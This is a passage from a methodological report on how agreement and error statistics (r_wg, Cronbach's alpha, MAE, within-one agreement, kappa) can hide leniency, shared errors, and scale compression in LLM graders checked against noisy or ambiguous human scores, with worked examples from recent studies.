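For the large skew, James and colleagues assumed that lenient raters without real information would give a 5 in 50% of cases, a 4 in 40% and a 3 in 10%. For the same ratings, r_wg is then 1 − 0.28/0.44 = 0.36 instead of 0.86.

The six-item values are much closer together, from 0.78 to 0.97, and James and colleagues regard this as an advantage of using several items. But the range narrows because r_wg(J) approaches 1 as items are added, whichever null distribution the researcher chooses, and not because the extra items provide information about how lenient the judges were.

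Using a skewed null distribution also fails when the shared bias is strongest. Five identical runs of Grader A have zero variance, so r_wg = 1 − 0/σ²_E = 1 for every null distribution. For Grader A and four humans, the null distribution with a large skew lowers r_wg from 0.90 to 0.55, but a researcher would have to suspect leniency before choosing it.

Researchers can't choose the null distribution from the scores alone. James and colleagues point out that a department head may get high ratings because the judges are lenient or because the head is excellent. They therefore advise researchers to look for other evidence, such as objective measures of performance or ratings from independent experts. A developer who has expert scores for the same answers can measure leniency directly with the signed error and doesn't need a null distribution.

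Researchers rarely make the correction. *Selecting Null Distributions When Calculating rwg* (Meyer, Mumford and colleagues, 2014) examined 440 uses of the index in 111 organizational research studies. Researchers did not name their null distribution in 76% of those uses. In the 106 uses where they did, 70% chose the uniform distribution, usually with little or no justification.

Meyer and colleagues suggest that researchers use the uniform distribution because it is easy to use, there was little guidance on choosing another, and it gives higher agreement. The last reason creates a conflict of interest, because the researchers who need to show that their raters agree also decide which biases to allow for.

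The choice of null distribution often matters. About two-thirds of the 440 calculations involved at least one condition that can bias ratings, such as time pressure or a lack of training. Of the values in this group above 0.70, 34% would have fallen below 0.70 with a slightly skewed null distribution, 56% with a moderately skewed one and 80% with a heavily skewed one. These percentages assume that authors who named no distribution used the uniform one, but the results were similar for authors who named theirs.

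### Is r_wg a measure of reliability?

James and colleagues called r_wg a reliability coefficient. Frank Schmidt and John Hunter objected in 1989 that nobody can compute the reliability of ratings of a single item. In classical test theory, reliability is the share of variation in scores that comes from true differences between items. A single item has no such differences, so all the variation in its ratings is error. Schmidt and Hunter instead proposed reporting the standard deviation of the ratings or the standard error of their mean.

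Steve Kozlowski and Keith Hattrup replied in 1992 that this criticism confused consistency with consensus (absolute agreement). Reliability coefficients measure consistency, which requires several items, but a researcher can measure consensus with one item. On this view, r_wg is a legitimate index with the wrong name. James, Demaree and Wolf themselves described it as a measure of agreement in the title of a 1993 article.

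In *The ad coefficient as a descriptive measure of the within-group agreement*, Kreuzpointner, Simon and Theis (2010) raise a different objection to the standard deviation, that it has no fixed reference point for judging whether a value is large or small. Their coefficient compares the raters' differences with the largest differences the scale allows. For scores of 5, 5, 4, 4, 3 and 2 on a five-point scale, it is 0.72, whereas r_wg is 0.32. The choice of reference point matters for deciding whether raters agree enough, but it doesn't help detect a shared bias. For five identical runs of Grader A, the standard deviation is zero and both coefficients are 1.

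### Panels of AI graders

r_wg appears to be rare in AI evaluation, where studies of panels mostly report Krippendorff's alpha, kappa, the intraclass correlation or ordinary correlations. But any index has the same limitation if its only input is the graders' scores.

A simple model shows why. Suppose a grader's score for an answer is

human score + c + u + e,

where c is an offset that all the graders share, u is an error that they share on that particular answer, and e is the grader's own random error, with variance v. The three kinds of error are unrelated, and c is the same for every answer. Differences between graders then come only from e, so r_wg is on average 1 − v/σ²_E. The mean squared error of the average of k graders is

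MSE = c² + variance of u + v/k.

If the constant bias c is one point on a five-point scale, and the variances of the shared error u and the individual error v are 0.25 and 0.2, the graders' r_wg is 0.90. A single grader has a mean squared error of 1.45. Averaging five graders reduces it only to 1.29, and no number of graders can bring it below 1.25. Krippendorff's alpha can make the graders look even better, because u tends to raise alpha by adding to the variation among answers.

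Repeated runs of one model usually share more errors than runs of different models, as with the graders that repeated the same position bias in every run. But different models can share errors too. Oren, Hertz-Palmor and colleagues (2026) had language models write descriptions of imaginary patients with post-traumatic stress disorder in *Generating Clinical Vignettes that Preserve Cognitive Formulations*. Some descriptions followed a detailed psychological model of the patient, and others used only basic facts such as age and type of trauma. Two doctors and three automated graders (Claude Opus 4.5 and two DeepSeek models) assessed 330 descriptions on 18 items. The table shows agreement on the 110 descriptions written from basic facts, measured with Gwet's AC1 or AC2.

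| Item | Two doctors | Three graders | All five raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clarity | 0.94 | 0.99 | 0.75 |
| Grounding | 0.94 | 0.96 | 0.66 |
| Patient's sense of threat | 0.67 | 0.55 | 0.10 |
| Harmful coping strategies | 0.36 | 0.25 | 0.11 |

The graders agreed closely on most items, with median agreement of 0.92 to 0.95 depending on the type of description. Grounding is the clearest example of doctors and graders agreeing within their own group but not with each other. If the five-rater figure is roughly an average over the ten possible pairs, agreement between a doctor and a grader on grounding was only about 0.46.

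The sense of threat is a weaker example, despite its more striking drop to 0.10, because the graders disagreed with each other as well as with the doctors. Oren and colleagues write that the graders' agreement on it stayed near the maximum, but they report a value of only 0.55.

The average scores suggest that one error behind the disagreement is a compressed scale. On a three-point scale for importance, the doctors gave an average of 2.94 to descriptions based on the psychological model and 2.23 to those based on basic facts. One of the DeepSeek graders, scoring a much larger sample, gave 2.82 and 2.54, so its gap between the two groups was less than half as large as the doctors'.

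In *M-GATE* (Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený, 2026), a test of language skills, models translate English sentences into another language and back, and three graders from different companies score from 1 to 5 how much of the meaning survived. The graders were checked against three professional linguists on 300 translations. The graders agreed with each other more than the linguists did, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.82 compared with 0.69, but the graders' scores were on average 0.21 points lower than the linguists'.

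Burkert and colleagues call this offset constant and conclude that it does not affect the ranking of models. That is reasonable for models tested on the same languages, provided the graders treat all models alike. But the offset varied between languages:

| Languages | Graders' average minus linguists' average |
|---|---|
| Widely used online, such as German and Japanese | −0.29 |
| Intermediate, such as Czech and Thai | −0.35 |
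| Rare online, such as Tigrinya and Dzongkha | 0.00 |

The graders were too strict on the first two groups but not on the third, so the benchmark probably understates how much worse models are at the rare languages. If the offsets hold beyond this sample, the error is about 0.3 points, or 0.07 on the 0-to-1 scale that Burkert and colleagues use for their results. They report a gap of 0.34 for recent models, so the main finding stands, but the true gap may be about a fifth larger.

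The graders also seem to share errors on particular translations. The average correlation was 0.83 between two graders and 0.71 between two linguists, but only about 0.65 between a grader and a linguist. Random error lowers all three figures. The usual correction divides 0.65 by the square root of 0.83 × 0.71, which gives 0.85. Averaging the scores of many more such graders and linguists would thus raise the correlation between the two groups to about 0.85 rather than 1.

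Graders can also agree closely on questions that have no settled answer. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026), three LLM graders and three human examiners scored 15 answers from the Thai bar exam. The average weighted kappa between pairs was 0.71 for the graders and 0.47 for the examiners. Nearly all the difference came from three answers on a point the regulations leave open. On the other twelve, alpha was 0.79 for the graders and 0.73 for the examiners. The graders' closer agreement on the three contested answers may reflect shared habits, since the rules did not determine a score. This is only suggestive, because there were so few answers and one examiner was responsible for much of the human disagreement.

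Graders can agree without using the scale sensibly. Sachdeva and Boudol estimated the severity at which nine language models moved from each answer option to the next when rating hate speech. These levels should rise from one option to the next, but for the question about violence they were out of order, so some options were not the most likely choice at any severity. Krippendorff's alpha for that question was still 0.76.

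### Cronbach's alpha

Another statistic that needs no human scores is Cronbach's alpha, which measures internal consistency, or how closely the items of a test or rubric go together. (It is unrelated to Krippendorff's alpha.) For K items,

alpha = K/(K − 1) × (1 − sum of the item variances / variance of the total score).

Adding a constant to all scores doesn't change these variances, so an offset has no effect on r_wg. The formula also gives a perfect agreement score to a grader that forms one overall impression of each answer and repeats it for every rubric item, even if the impression is wrong.

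*Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (Zhu, 2026) tested r_wg on answers whose correct scores were known. Zhu created 210 short answers to science questions, each with a checklist of ten facts. Claude Haiku 4.5 marked each fact as present or absent, and produced usable verdicts for 180 answers. It was lenient, accepting 10.4% of the absent facts but rejecting only 0.1% of those present. On average, it credited each answer with 0.46 facts too many.

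Zhu used KR-20, the form of Cronbach's alpha for yes/no items. It was 0.5223 for the lenient grader's verdicts and 0.5231 for the correct verdicts, so a perfect grader would have had almost the same value as the lenient one.

The close match was partly luck. When Zhu added random errors to the correct verdicts at the grader's error rates, the coefficient fell to 0.47 on average. The grader's real errors tended to occur together in the same answers, which made the items seem more consistent with each other and raised the coefficient again. The 95% interval for the difference between the two values, −0.07 to +0.07, is also compatible with a modest effect in either direction.

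The variety of the answers also matters, as it does for correlation and weighted kappa, but here it had a much larger effect. In simulations with the grader's overall error rate of 4.7%, the coefficient ranged from 0.01 when the answers were all of similar quality to 0.68 when their quality varied widely. Zhu notes that Feuer and colleagues used Cronbach's alpha to compare four graders on one benchmark. Using the same benchmark for all four removes the effect of the answers, but repeated errors can raise a grader's alpha, so the grader with the highest value may not be the most accurate.

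Zhu found a similar problem with Livingston–Lewis accuracy, which estimates from one set of scores how often pass or fail decisions are correct. At four possible pass marks, it estimated the accuracy of the error-free verdicts at only 0.75 to 0.85. The method treats the ten facts as a sample from a longer list of possible facts, and counts variation due to that sampling as error. That makes sense for an exam board that might have asked other questions, but it is little help in assessing a grader that has to apply a fixed checklist.

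Zhu recommends computing any such coefficient on the correct verdicts as well as on the grader's, to show what value an error-free grader would get. This requires known answers for at least part of the sample. A developer who has those can also calculate the rates of false acceptance and false rejection, which are more useful because they show the direction of the grader's errors.

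## What do mean absolute error and "within one point" leave out?

Many papers also report how far a grader's scores are from the human scores. These figures are easier to read than kappa or alpha because they are in points on the scale or percentages of answers. But a grader can do well on all of them without using the ends of the scale.

### Four measures of error

All four common measures start from the difference g − h between the grader's score and the human score for the same answer.

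| Measure | Calculation | Grader A | Grader B | Grader C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean absolute error (MAE) | average size of g − h, ignoring the sign | 1.0 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Root mean squared error (RMSE) | square root of the average of (g − h)² | 1.0 | 0.71 | 1.0 |
| Signed error | average of g − h, keeping the sign | +1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Within-one agreement | share of answers where g and h differ by at most one point | 100% | 100% | 100% |

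RMSE gives more weight to large errors. Four answers with errors of 4, 0, 0 and 0 have an MAE of 1 but an RMSE of 2. If all the errors are the same size, as they are for A and C, MAE and RMSE are equal.

MAE is the same for A's offset, which is easy to correct, and C's random errors. The mean signed error distinguishes A from C, but it is zero for both B and C, so it doesn't show B's compression. Within-one agreement, also called adjacent agreement, is perfect for all three, although A and C never give the same score as the humans. Test developers still use it as evidence. For example, *An Evaluation of Automated Scoring of NAPLAN Persuasive Writing* cites it, along with weighted kappa, Pearson's r and exact agreement, in support of software for Australia's national writing test.

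### Reading MAE and signed error together

The mean signed error can't be larger in size than MAE, and the two are the same size only if no errors run in opposite directions. Upward errors contribute (MAE + mean signed error)/2 to MAE, and downward errors contribute (MAE − mean signed error)/2, so a reader with both figures can tell how one-sided the errors are.

*How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?* (Han, Shin and colleagues, 2026) reports only the MAE. Five language models interpreted excerpts from interviews with teachers, and an automated grader and four people rated the interpretations. The MAE between the grader's and the humans' average scores for the five models was 0.91 on a five-point scale. The grader's average was higher for every model, by 0.56 to 1.15 points, so the signed error was also +0.91. Leniency may not explain the whole gap, because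 the grader and the humans used somewhat different criteria.

The grader's errors on individual interpretations went in both directions. It gave one interpretation 2.00 for faithfulness when the humans' overall score was 4.89, and gave another 5.00 when the humans' score was 2.22. Errors like these cancel if a researcher averages the scores before taking absolute differences. Li and colleagues also averaged first, over six graders and twelve people. The resulting MAE was 11.1% of the 0-to-5 scale, but the individual graders' MAEs were between 13.5% and 21.7%. A developer who plans to use one grader needs that grader's own MAE.

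A large MAE with a small signed error is harder to interpret. *Benchmarking Frontier LLMs on Arabic Cultural and Sociolinguistic Knowledge* (2026) compares five graders with human experts on 302 answers. Grok 4.3 had large errors in both directions that nearly cancelled, and the paper concludes that its grading was erratic rather than systematically biased. That may be right, but compression can also produce this pattern. To tell the two apart, readers need the average error at each level of human score, or at least the standard deviations of the human and grader scores, which Kucia and colleagues report next to MAE and signed error.

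### A grader that always answers 3

None of the four measures shows how well a grader would do if it ignored the answers. This can be calculated for the 1,000 essays that Rangel and Davalos drew from the ASAP 2.0 collection, which humans had scored from 1 to 6.

| Human score | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of essays | 79 | 267 | 372 | 210 | 62 | 10 |

Suppose a grader gives every essay a 3. It matches the human score on 372 essays and is within one point on 267 + 372 + 210 = 849. Its total absolute error is 79 × 2 + 267 + 210 + 62 × 2 + 10 × 3 = 789 points, so its MAE is 0.79. The average human score is 2.94, so its average signed error is +0.06. Its weighted kappa is zero, because a constant score has no covariance with the human scores.

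Rangel and Davalos had 18 open-weight models score all 1,000 essays. Four Claude models scored the first 50. Within-one agreement for the open-weight models ranged from 82% to 95%, but the constant grader reached 85%, so these rates are less impressive than they look.

| | Exact agreement | Within one point | Signed error | Weighted kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 3 | 37% | 85% | +0.06 | 0 |
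| gpt-oss-20b | 36% | 82% | −0.49 | 0.27 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 45% | 93% | −0.01 | 0.49 |
| GLM-5.2 | 48% | 94% | +0.10 | 0.60 |

The constant grader beats gpt-oss-20b on exact agreement, within-one agreement and signed error. It also has the lower MAE, since the published figures imply an MAE of at least 0.81 for gpt-oss-20b. Only weighted kappa correctly ranks gpt-oss-20b higher, since it has some ability to distinguish good essays from bad ones, while the constant grader has none.

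*Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy* omits this baseline. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 16 managers scored the same ten business decisions on four criteria, from 1 to 5. Claude was within one point of the managers' average in 57.5% of the 40 comparisons, which the paper calls acceptable. But the managers' average across all 40 was 4.58. A grader that always answered 5 would have been within one point in at least 60% of the comparisons, since otherwise the overall average would have been lower.

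The main problem was that Claude scored the decisions about one point lower than the managers did, with an average of 3.53. The difference was largest (−1.46) for how well the decisions respected the stated constraints, even though Claude ranked the decisions on that criterion in nearly the same order as the managers (ρ = 0.90).

A small MAE also means little when the human scores vary little, as they probably did for the summaries in Li and colleagues' study. On MT-Bench, their graders had an even smaller MAE, 8.5% of the scale, but an intraclass correlation of only 0.52.

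### Compression in 18 models

All 18 open-weight models in Rangel and Davalos's study compressed the scale. Of their scores, 97% were 2, 3 or 4, compared with 85% of human scores. The median model's scores had 0.62 times the spread of human scores. On average, the models gave 4.00 to essays humans scored 6, and 2.15 to essays humans scored 1.

The signed error does not reveal this compression. Kimi-K2.6 had a signed error of −0.01 but compressed its scores like the other models. The signed error also varied across models, from −0.49 to +0.28, while the compression appeared in every model family and size. *MAGIC* (2025), another study of essay grading, also found that the models' scores stayed near the average while humans used the full range.

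A signed error near zero can also hide errors that depend on a feature of the essays, such as length. Human scores in the sample correlated strongly with length (ρ = 0.73), but the models' scores correlated much less (median ρ = 0.42). The median model scored the shortest fifth of the essays 0.52 points too high and the longest fifth 0.78 points too low.

Combining models didn't solve the problem, because they all compressed the range of scores. The median score of the three best models had a weighted kappa of 0.594, and the median of 17 models had 0.535. Both were below the 0.604 that GLM-5.2 achieved alone.

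### Why an unsure grader should compress

Compression is sometimes the best way to reduce squared error. Suppose a grader assigns equal probability to an essay deserving a 3 or a 5. If it answers 4, it is certain to be one point off, so the expected squared error is 1. If it answers 5, it has an even chance of being two points off, so the expected squared error is 2. To minimize expected squared error, the grader should therefore answer 4, even though it assigns no probability to 4 being the correct score.

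The same reasoning applies to a whole set of scores. With no offset, the mean squared error from the earlier decomposition is SD₁² + SD₂² − 2·r·SD₁·SD₂, where SD₁ is the grader's standard deviation, SD₂ the humans' and r their correlation. Completing the square gives

MSE = (SD₁ − r·SD₂)² + SD₂²·(1 − r²).

The grader can't change the second part by stretching or shrinking its scores. The first part is zero when SD₁ = r·SD₂, the optimal spread mentioned earlier. The less accurate the grader is, the more it should shrink its scores toward the mean. If r is zero, it should give every answer the average score.

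The next table compares two graders that each correlate with human scores at r = 0.6. The human scores have a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 1. The table assumes that each grader's average score changes linearly with the human score.

| | Spread of 0.6 | Spread of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean squared error | 0.64 | 0.80 |
| Average human score when the grader gives a 4 | 4.0 | 3.6 |
| Average grader score when the human gives a 5 | 3.7 | 4.2 |

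The second row is the best argument for compression. When the compressed grader gives a 4, the answer deserves a 4 on average, while a 4 from the grader with the full spread is usually too generous. The drawback, shown in the third row, is that the compressed grader underrates excellent answers by more than the other grader does.

Gupta and colleagues describe the same trade-off in models of river flow. When a model is tuned to minimise squared error, the measured flows for any given forecast tend to average out to that forecast, but the model underestimates peak flows. In a model of the Pitten River in Austria, measured flow rose by 0.96 units for each extra unit of simulated flow, so the forecasts were almost unbiased. But simulated flow rose by only 0.77 units for each extra unit of measured flow. They point out that the second figure is the one that matters for knowing whether the model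 would have predicted a flood.

*Pitch accent speakers exhibit speech-to-song transformation accompanied by reduced musicality ratings* summarises the philosopher Igor Douven's similar argument about human raters. He holds that choosing the middle of a scale can be a rational response to uncertainty, because an extreme answer requires strong evidence.

Language models may compress their scores for this reason. The median model in Rangel and Davalos's study had a rank correlation of 0.53 with the human scores. If we treat that as an estimate of r, the spread that minimizes squared error would be about 0.53 times the human spread. The actual figure was 0.62, so the models compressed slightly less than an ideal grader with the same accuracy would. This fits the argument but doesn't prove it, because the models had only a rubric and no information about how human scores were distributed. Some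 of the pull toward the middle may also be regression to the mean, since the human scores contain errors too.

### What stretching the scores achieves

If uncertainty leads models to compress their scores, stretching those scores should identify more of the extreme essays but also produce more large errors. To test this, Rangel and Davalos used 100 human-scored essays to set cut-points, the boundaries on a model's output where each final score begins. They checked the results on the other 900 essays and averaged them over 40 random splits.

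| Method | Weighted kappa | 5s and 6s scored 5 or 6 | 1s scored 1 | Wrong by two points or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best model, unadjusted | 0.575 | 9% | 21% | 6.6% |
| Best model with cut-points | 0.538 | 53% | 54% | 19.6% |
| Average of three best models with cut-points | 0.621 | 49% | 52% | 10.2% |
| Essay length alone with cut-points | 0.688 | 58% | 35% | 6.1% |
| Three best models plus length, with cut-points | 0.758 | 71% | 45% | 3.2% |

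Stretching the best model's scores raised the share of top essays it recognised from 9% to 53% but tripled the number of large errors. This is partly because a single model gives only whole-number scores, which leaves few places to put the boundaries. Averaging three models' scores helps, but large errors were still more common than before the stretching.

Only adding information improved both ends of the trade-off. Essay length alone did better than any of the open-weight models, and length combined with the three best models reached a weighted kappa of 0.758, close to the 0.745 reported between human raters. With only 25 human-scored essays, the combination reached 0.716. It averaged 0.74 on essay questions left out of the calibration, but fell to 0.63 on one whose essays were unusually long.

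Rangel and Davalos conclude that calibration, rather than capacity, limits the models' scores. Their results only partly support this. Calibrating the scores without using essay length raised weighted kappa to at most 0.621 in the table, so most of the improvement came from length, which helps predict human raters' scores. More capable models may also need less calibration. Without it, Claude Fable 5.1 had a weighted kappa of 0.748 and Claude Opus 5.5 had 0.734 on the 50 essays they scored. With so few essays, however, the 95% interval for Fable is 0.59 to 0.85.

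Adding length also has the drawback of rewarding students for writing more. Rangel and Davalos advise against using it for decisions that matter to students and recommend it as a baseline instead.

### Missing the rare cases

Average error is a poor measure of how a grader handles extreme cases because there are few of them. A grader could score every 2, 3 and 4 in the essay sample perfectly, but give a 2 to every essay that deserves a 1 and a 4 to every essay that deserves a 5 or 6. It would misgrade all 151 of the weakest and strongest essays. Yet its MAE would be 0.16, its signed error would be zero to two decimal places, it would be within one point on 99% of the essays, and even its weighted kappa would be 0.90.

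The real models were close to this at the extremes. The median model matched the human score on 3% of the 72 essays that humans scored 5 or 6, and on 8% of the 79 essays that humans scored 1.

Within-one agreement rewards a grader for avoiding the ends of the scale. A score of 1 is within one point of a 1 or a 2, but a score of 2 is within one point of a 1, a 2 or a 3. Replacing every 1 with a 2, or every 6 with a 5, therefore can't lower within-one agreement and may raise it.

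In *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters*, Zhang, Elluri and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in a dementia screening test. Doctors ask patients to draw a clock and score the drawing from 0 (not recognisable as a clock) to 5 (accurate). The researchers compared language models with image models trained on such drawings. Their sample had 597 drawings, about 100 at each score, so a grader that always answered 3 would be within one point on only 50% of them and have an MAE of 1.49. High within-one agreement is therefore better evidence here than in the essay sample.

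| | Best trained image model | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| MAE | 0.52 | 0.67 |
| RMSE | 0.87 | 0.95 |
| Within one point | 91% | 92% |
| Drawings scored too close to the middle | 25.6% | 34.0% |

GPT-5 looks as good as the trained model on within-one agreement. But it scored 57 of the 97 worst drawings as 1 and 60 of the 100 best as 4. Within-one agreement counts all 117 scores as successes.

GPT-5 made more errors overall than the trained model, which weakens the evidence Zhang and colleagues see in the last row of the table that GPT-5 pulls scores toward the middle more. The published MAE, RMSE and within-one figures imply that GPT-5 missed the exact score on about 57% of the drawings and the trained model on about 42%. Given those rates, about 60% of each model's errors were toward the middle, which is the only possible direction for an error on a drawing whose correct score is 0 or 5.

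GPT-5 also had trouble telling the best drawings from the second best. It gave a 5 to 26 of the drawings that deserved a 4 but to only 22 of those that deserved a 5. Zhang and colleagues think this shows that GPT-5 can use the top score but tends not to. It could equally mean that GPT-5 can't distinguish a 4 from a 5, in which case stretching its scores would not help.

Adding 30 scored example drawings to the prompt, five for each score, lowered GPT-5's MAE from 0.67 to 0.56 and raised within-one agreement to 94%. The share of perfect drawings that it scored correctly rose from 22% to 52%. The examples helped much less at the bottom of the scale, where GPT-5 still scored 59% of the worst drawings too high.

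## How does disagreement among human graders affect the check?

Researchers check a grader against human scores, which also contain errors. If two people give the same answer different scores, no grader can match both. Noise in the human scores can make a good grader look poor, a mediocre one look better than people, and an unbiased one seem to compress its scores into too narrow a range.

### Noise in the reference

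Suppose each human score is the score that the answer deserves plus a random error. Let S be the standard deviation of the deserved scores and σ the standard deviation of the errors. Two people's scores then have a correlation of

R = S² / (S² + σ²).

A perfect grader, which always gives the deserved score, has a correlation of only √R with one person's scores. Averaging the scores of k people reduces the error variance to σ²/k, so the perfect grader's correlation with their mean rises to S/√(S² + σ²/k).

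| Correlation between two people | Perfect grader and one person | Perfect grader and the mean of three people | Grader as noisy as one person and the mean of three people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.55 | 0.75 | 0.41 |
| 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.87 | 0.61 |
| 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.96 | 0.86 |

The values in the second and third columns are below 1 only because of noise in the human scores. This noise also lowers the other agreement indices. When two human graders' scores correlate at 0.50, the perfect grader's weighted kappa with one of them is 0.67, below the usual threshold of 0.70.

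The last column shows the opposite problem. An automated grader exactly as noisy as a person has a correlation of 0.61 with the mean score of three people, while any two of those people have a correlation of only 0.50 with each other. The grader seems more accurate than they are because averaging the three scores removes much of their noise, whereas a comparison between two people includes the noise of both.

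Random human errors don't shift the mean signed error, because they average to zero. They only make it less precise, contributing σ/√n to its standard error for n answers, where σ is the standard deviation of the human errors. If σ is 0.7 points, 100 answers with one human score each are enough to measure an offset to within about 0.14 points (two standard errors). Noisy human scores may therefore explain a low correlation, but not a large offset.

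*When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) shows how pooling affects real validations by reanalysing three studies of graders in software engineering. In one of those studies, six people and GPT-4 scored 400 commit messages, the notes in which programmers describe a change to their code, for how well each explained the reason for the change.

The table gives Krippendorff's alpha. The raw gap is the people's agreement with each other minus GPT-4's agreement with their median. The matched gap replaces the first figure with a fairer baseline, in which each person in turn is left out and compared with the median of the other five. A negative gap favours GPT-4. (Rounding explains the small discrepancies.)

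| | All 400 messages | 200 contested messages |
|---|---|---|
| People with each other | 0.69 | 0.40 |
| GPT-4 with the median of six people | 0.75 | 0.63 |
| One person with the median of the other five | 0.78 | 0.57 |
| Raw gap | −0.05 | −0.24 |
| Matched gap | +0.03 | −0.06 |

Over all messages, GPT-4 seems slightly better than people by the raw gap and slightly worse by the matched gap. On contested messages, where the highest and lowest human scores were at least two points apart, the fairer baseline removes most of GPT-4's apparent lead. He and colleagues made nine such comparisons over all items across the three studies. The original grader was below the left-out person in all nine, though not always significantly.

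### Easy and contested items

An overall figure can also hide failure on one kind of item. Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2024) showed this in *Beyond Correlation* using MNLI, a set of about 10,000 sentence pairs. Five people judged whether the second sentence of each pair follows from the first, contradicts it, or neither. Claude 3 Sonnet labelled each pair 20 times, and its most frequent label counted as its answer. The last two columns again give Krippendorff's alpha.

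| Sentence pairs | Share of pairs | People with each other | Sonnet with the human majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| All five people agree | 58% | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| Four of the five agree | 25% | 0.39 | 0.66 |
| Fewer agree | 16% | 0.04 | 0.37 |

Sonnet disagreed with the human majority on 11% of the pairs on which all five people agreed. It still looks as good as a person in the first row because the overall figure includes contested pairs, where its agreement was high and people agreed little with each other.

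If two people disagree on a yes/no label, a random grader will always match one of them. Elangovan and colleagues simulated a random grader and found that it could appear to agree with people better than they agreed with each other when many items were contested. They recommend reporting agreement separately for clear and contested items.

However, their standard for the clear items is too strict. They argue that if automated graders approximated the human majority, the gap would disappear on items where people agree perfectly. But people have an alpha of 1.00 on those items only because the researchers selected the items for unanimity, and a sixth person would probably disagree with some of the labels. He and colleagues tested this on the commit messages by counting an item as clear when five people agreed on it unanimously. A sixth person's alpha with those five was 0.76 for how well a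 message explained the reason for a change and 0.93 for how well it described the change. GPT-4 still did significantly worse than the sixth person, so automated graders do fail on clear items, but by less than a comparison with 1.00 implies.

Selection has the opposite effect on contested items. Choosing items because certain people disagreed on them guarantees that those people will agree poorly on the chosen items, but it doesn't limit how well anyone else can agree with them. In another of the three studies, three people rated how adequately 1,163 short summaries described pieces of code. On the contested summaries, GPT-4-turbo's alpha was 0.43 higher than the left-out person's for both programming languages, even with the matched baseline.

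He and colleagues then put a person in the grader's place and used only the other two people's disagreement to choose the contested summaries. This person also "beat" the other two, by 0.48 for Java and 0.39 for Python. GPT-4-turbo's lead over the same pairs of people was smaller, 0.26 and 0.30, so its original lead was not evidence that it judged difficult summaries better than people do. For the commit messages, they used three people's ratings to choose the contested items and measured agreement with the other three. GPT-4's lead in explaining reasons, which had already fallen from 0.24 to 0.06, fell to 0.03.

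Disagreement among human graders doesn't always make an automated grader look better. When GPT-4 scored how well a message described the change, its overall alpha was 0.41. Its alpha was 0.87 on the 34 messages that all six people scored alike, but only 0.15 on the 180 contested messages, where a left-out person reached 0.34.

### Why an unbiased grader can look compressed

One way to look for compression is to group the answers by human score and compute the grader's average score in each group. If the human scores are noisy, this test shows compression even in a perfect grader.

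Suppose 48 answers are scored from 1 to 5, and 16 deserve a 2, 16 a 3 and 16 a 4. A person gives the deserved score half the time, a point too low a quarter of the time and a point too high the rest of the time. This person gives a 1 to four answers. All four deserve a 2, so a perfect grader's average for them is 2. The person gives a 2 to twelve answers, of which eight deserve a 2 and four deserve a 3, so the perfect grader's average for them is (8 × 2 + 4 × 3)/12 = 2.33. The table continues the calculation and adds a second person with the same error rates and a grader whose scores are half as far from 3 as the deserved scores.

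| First person's score | Number of answers | Perfect grader's average | Second person's average | Halving grader's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.50 |
| 2 | 12 | 2.33 | 2.33 | 2.67 |
| 3 | 16 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| 4 | 12 | 3.67 | 3.67 | 3.33 |
| 5 | 4 | 4.00 | 4.00 | 3.50 |

The perfect grader seems a point too lenient on the answers the first person scored 1 and a point too strict on those scored 5, because all of those 1s and 5s are mistakes. This is regression to the mean. The most extreme scores are the most likely to contain an error that pushed them away from the average, so a second measurement of the same answers tends to be closer to it.

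Grouping the answers by one person's score and comparing the grader with another person solves this problem. The second person's errors did not affect the grouping, so they average out within each group. The perfect grader then matches the second person in every row. The halving grader is still half a point too high in the first row and half a point too low in the last, so the test detects real compression.

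This works only if the two people's errors are independent. It fails if the second person has seen the first one's scores, or if both misread the rubric in the same way. It can also mislead at the ends of the scale, where people can err in only one direction. If an answer deserves a 5, the top score, human scores for it will average less than 5, and a perfect grader will look slightly too generous.

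Comparing standard deviations has a similar problem, since noise increases the standard deviation of one person's scores. A perfect grader's standard deviation would be √R times one person's, where R is the agreement between human raters. For the essays that Rangel and Davalos studied, R was 0.745, which implies a ratio of about 0.86, so human noise alone can't explain the median ratio of 0.62 they found.

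### Answers with more than one defensible score

Human graders may disagree because the question is ambiguous, whereas this report has so far assumed that each answer deserves one score and that disagreement is error. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, distinguish three sources of variation in human labels: real differences in how people interpret the question, lapses of attention, and having to choose one label when several seem reasonable.

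The third source can lead a developer to choose the wrong grader. Suppose that of 100 online comments, 20 are clearly toxic, 50 are clearly harmless, and 30 could reasonably be called either. People who must choose one label call all 30 of these harmless.

| | Grader X | Grader Y |
|---|---|---|
| Clearly toxic comments flagged (of 20) | 10 | 20 |
| Clearly harmless comments flagged (of 50) | 0 | 0 |
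| Ambiguous comments flagged (of 30) | 0 | 30 |
| Agreement with people's single choices | 90% | 70% |

Grader X scores higher on agreement than Y, although X misses half the clearly toxic comments and Y makes no clear mistakes. If a website wants to remove every comment that at least half of its raters could reasonably call toxic, 50 comments qualify. Y flags exactly those 50, while X flags 10. Even the signed error depends on how people gave their labels. Y's toxicity rate is 30 points too high when raters must each choose one label, but exactly right under the website's rule.

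Guerdan and colleagues had five commercial language models grade toxicity in Civil Comments, a set of comments from news sites. The model chosen by the usual validation methods performed 34% worse than the one chosen by a method that allows for ambiguous items. The researchers propose letting raters mark every label they find reasonable. For yes/no questions, a "maybe" option with clear instructions on when to use it provides the same information.

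Existing data sets are harder to correct because they usually contain only one label from each rater for each item, so estimating how many raters would have accepted another label requires assumptions. Guerdan and colleagues assume, for example, that raters who find the same labels reasonable choose among them with the same probabilities, which seems unlikely for people with different views of toxicity.

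### Is agreeing as well as people do enough?

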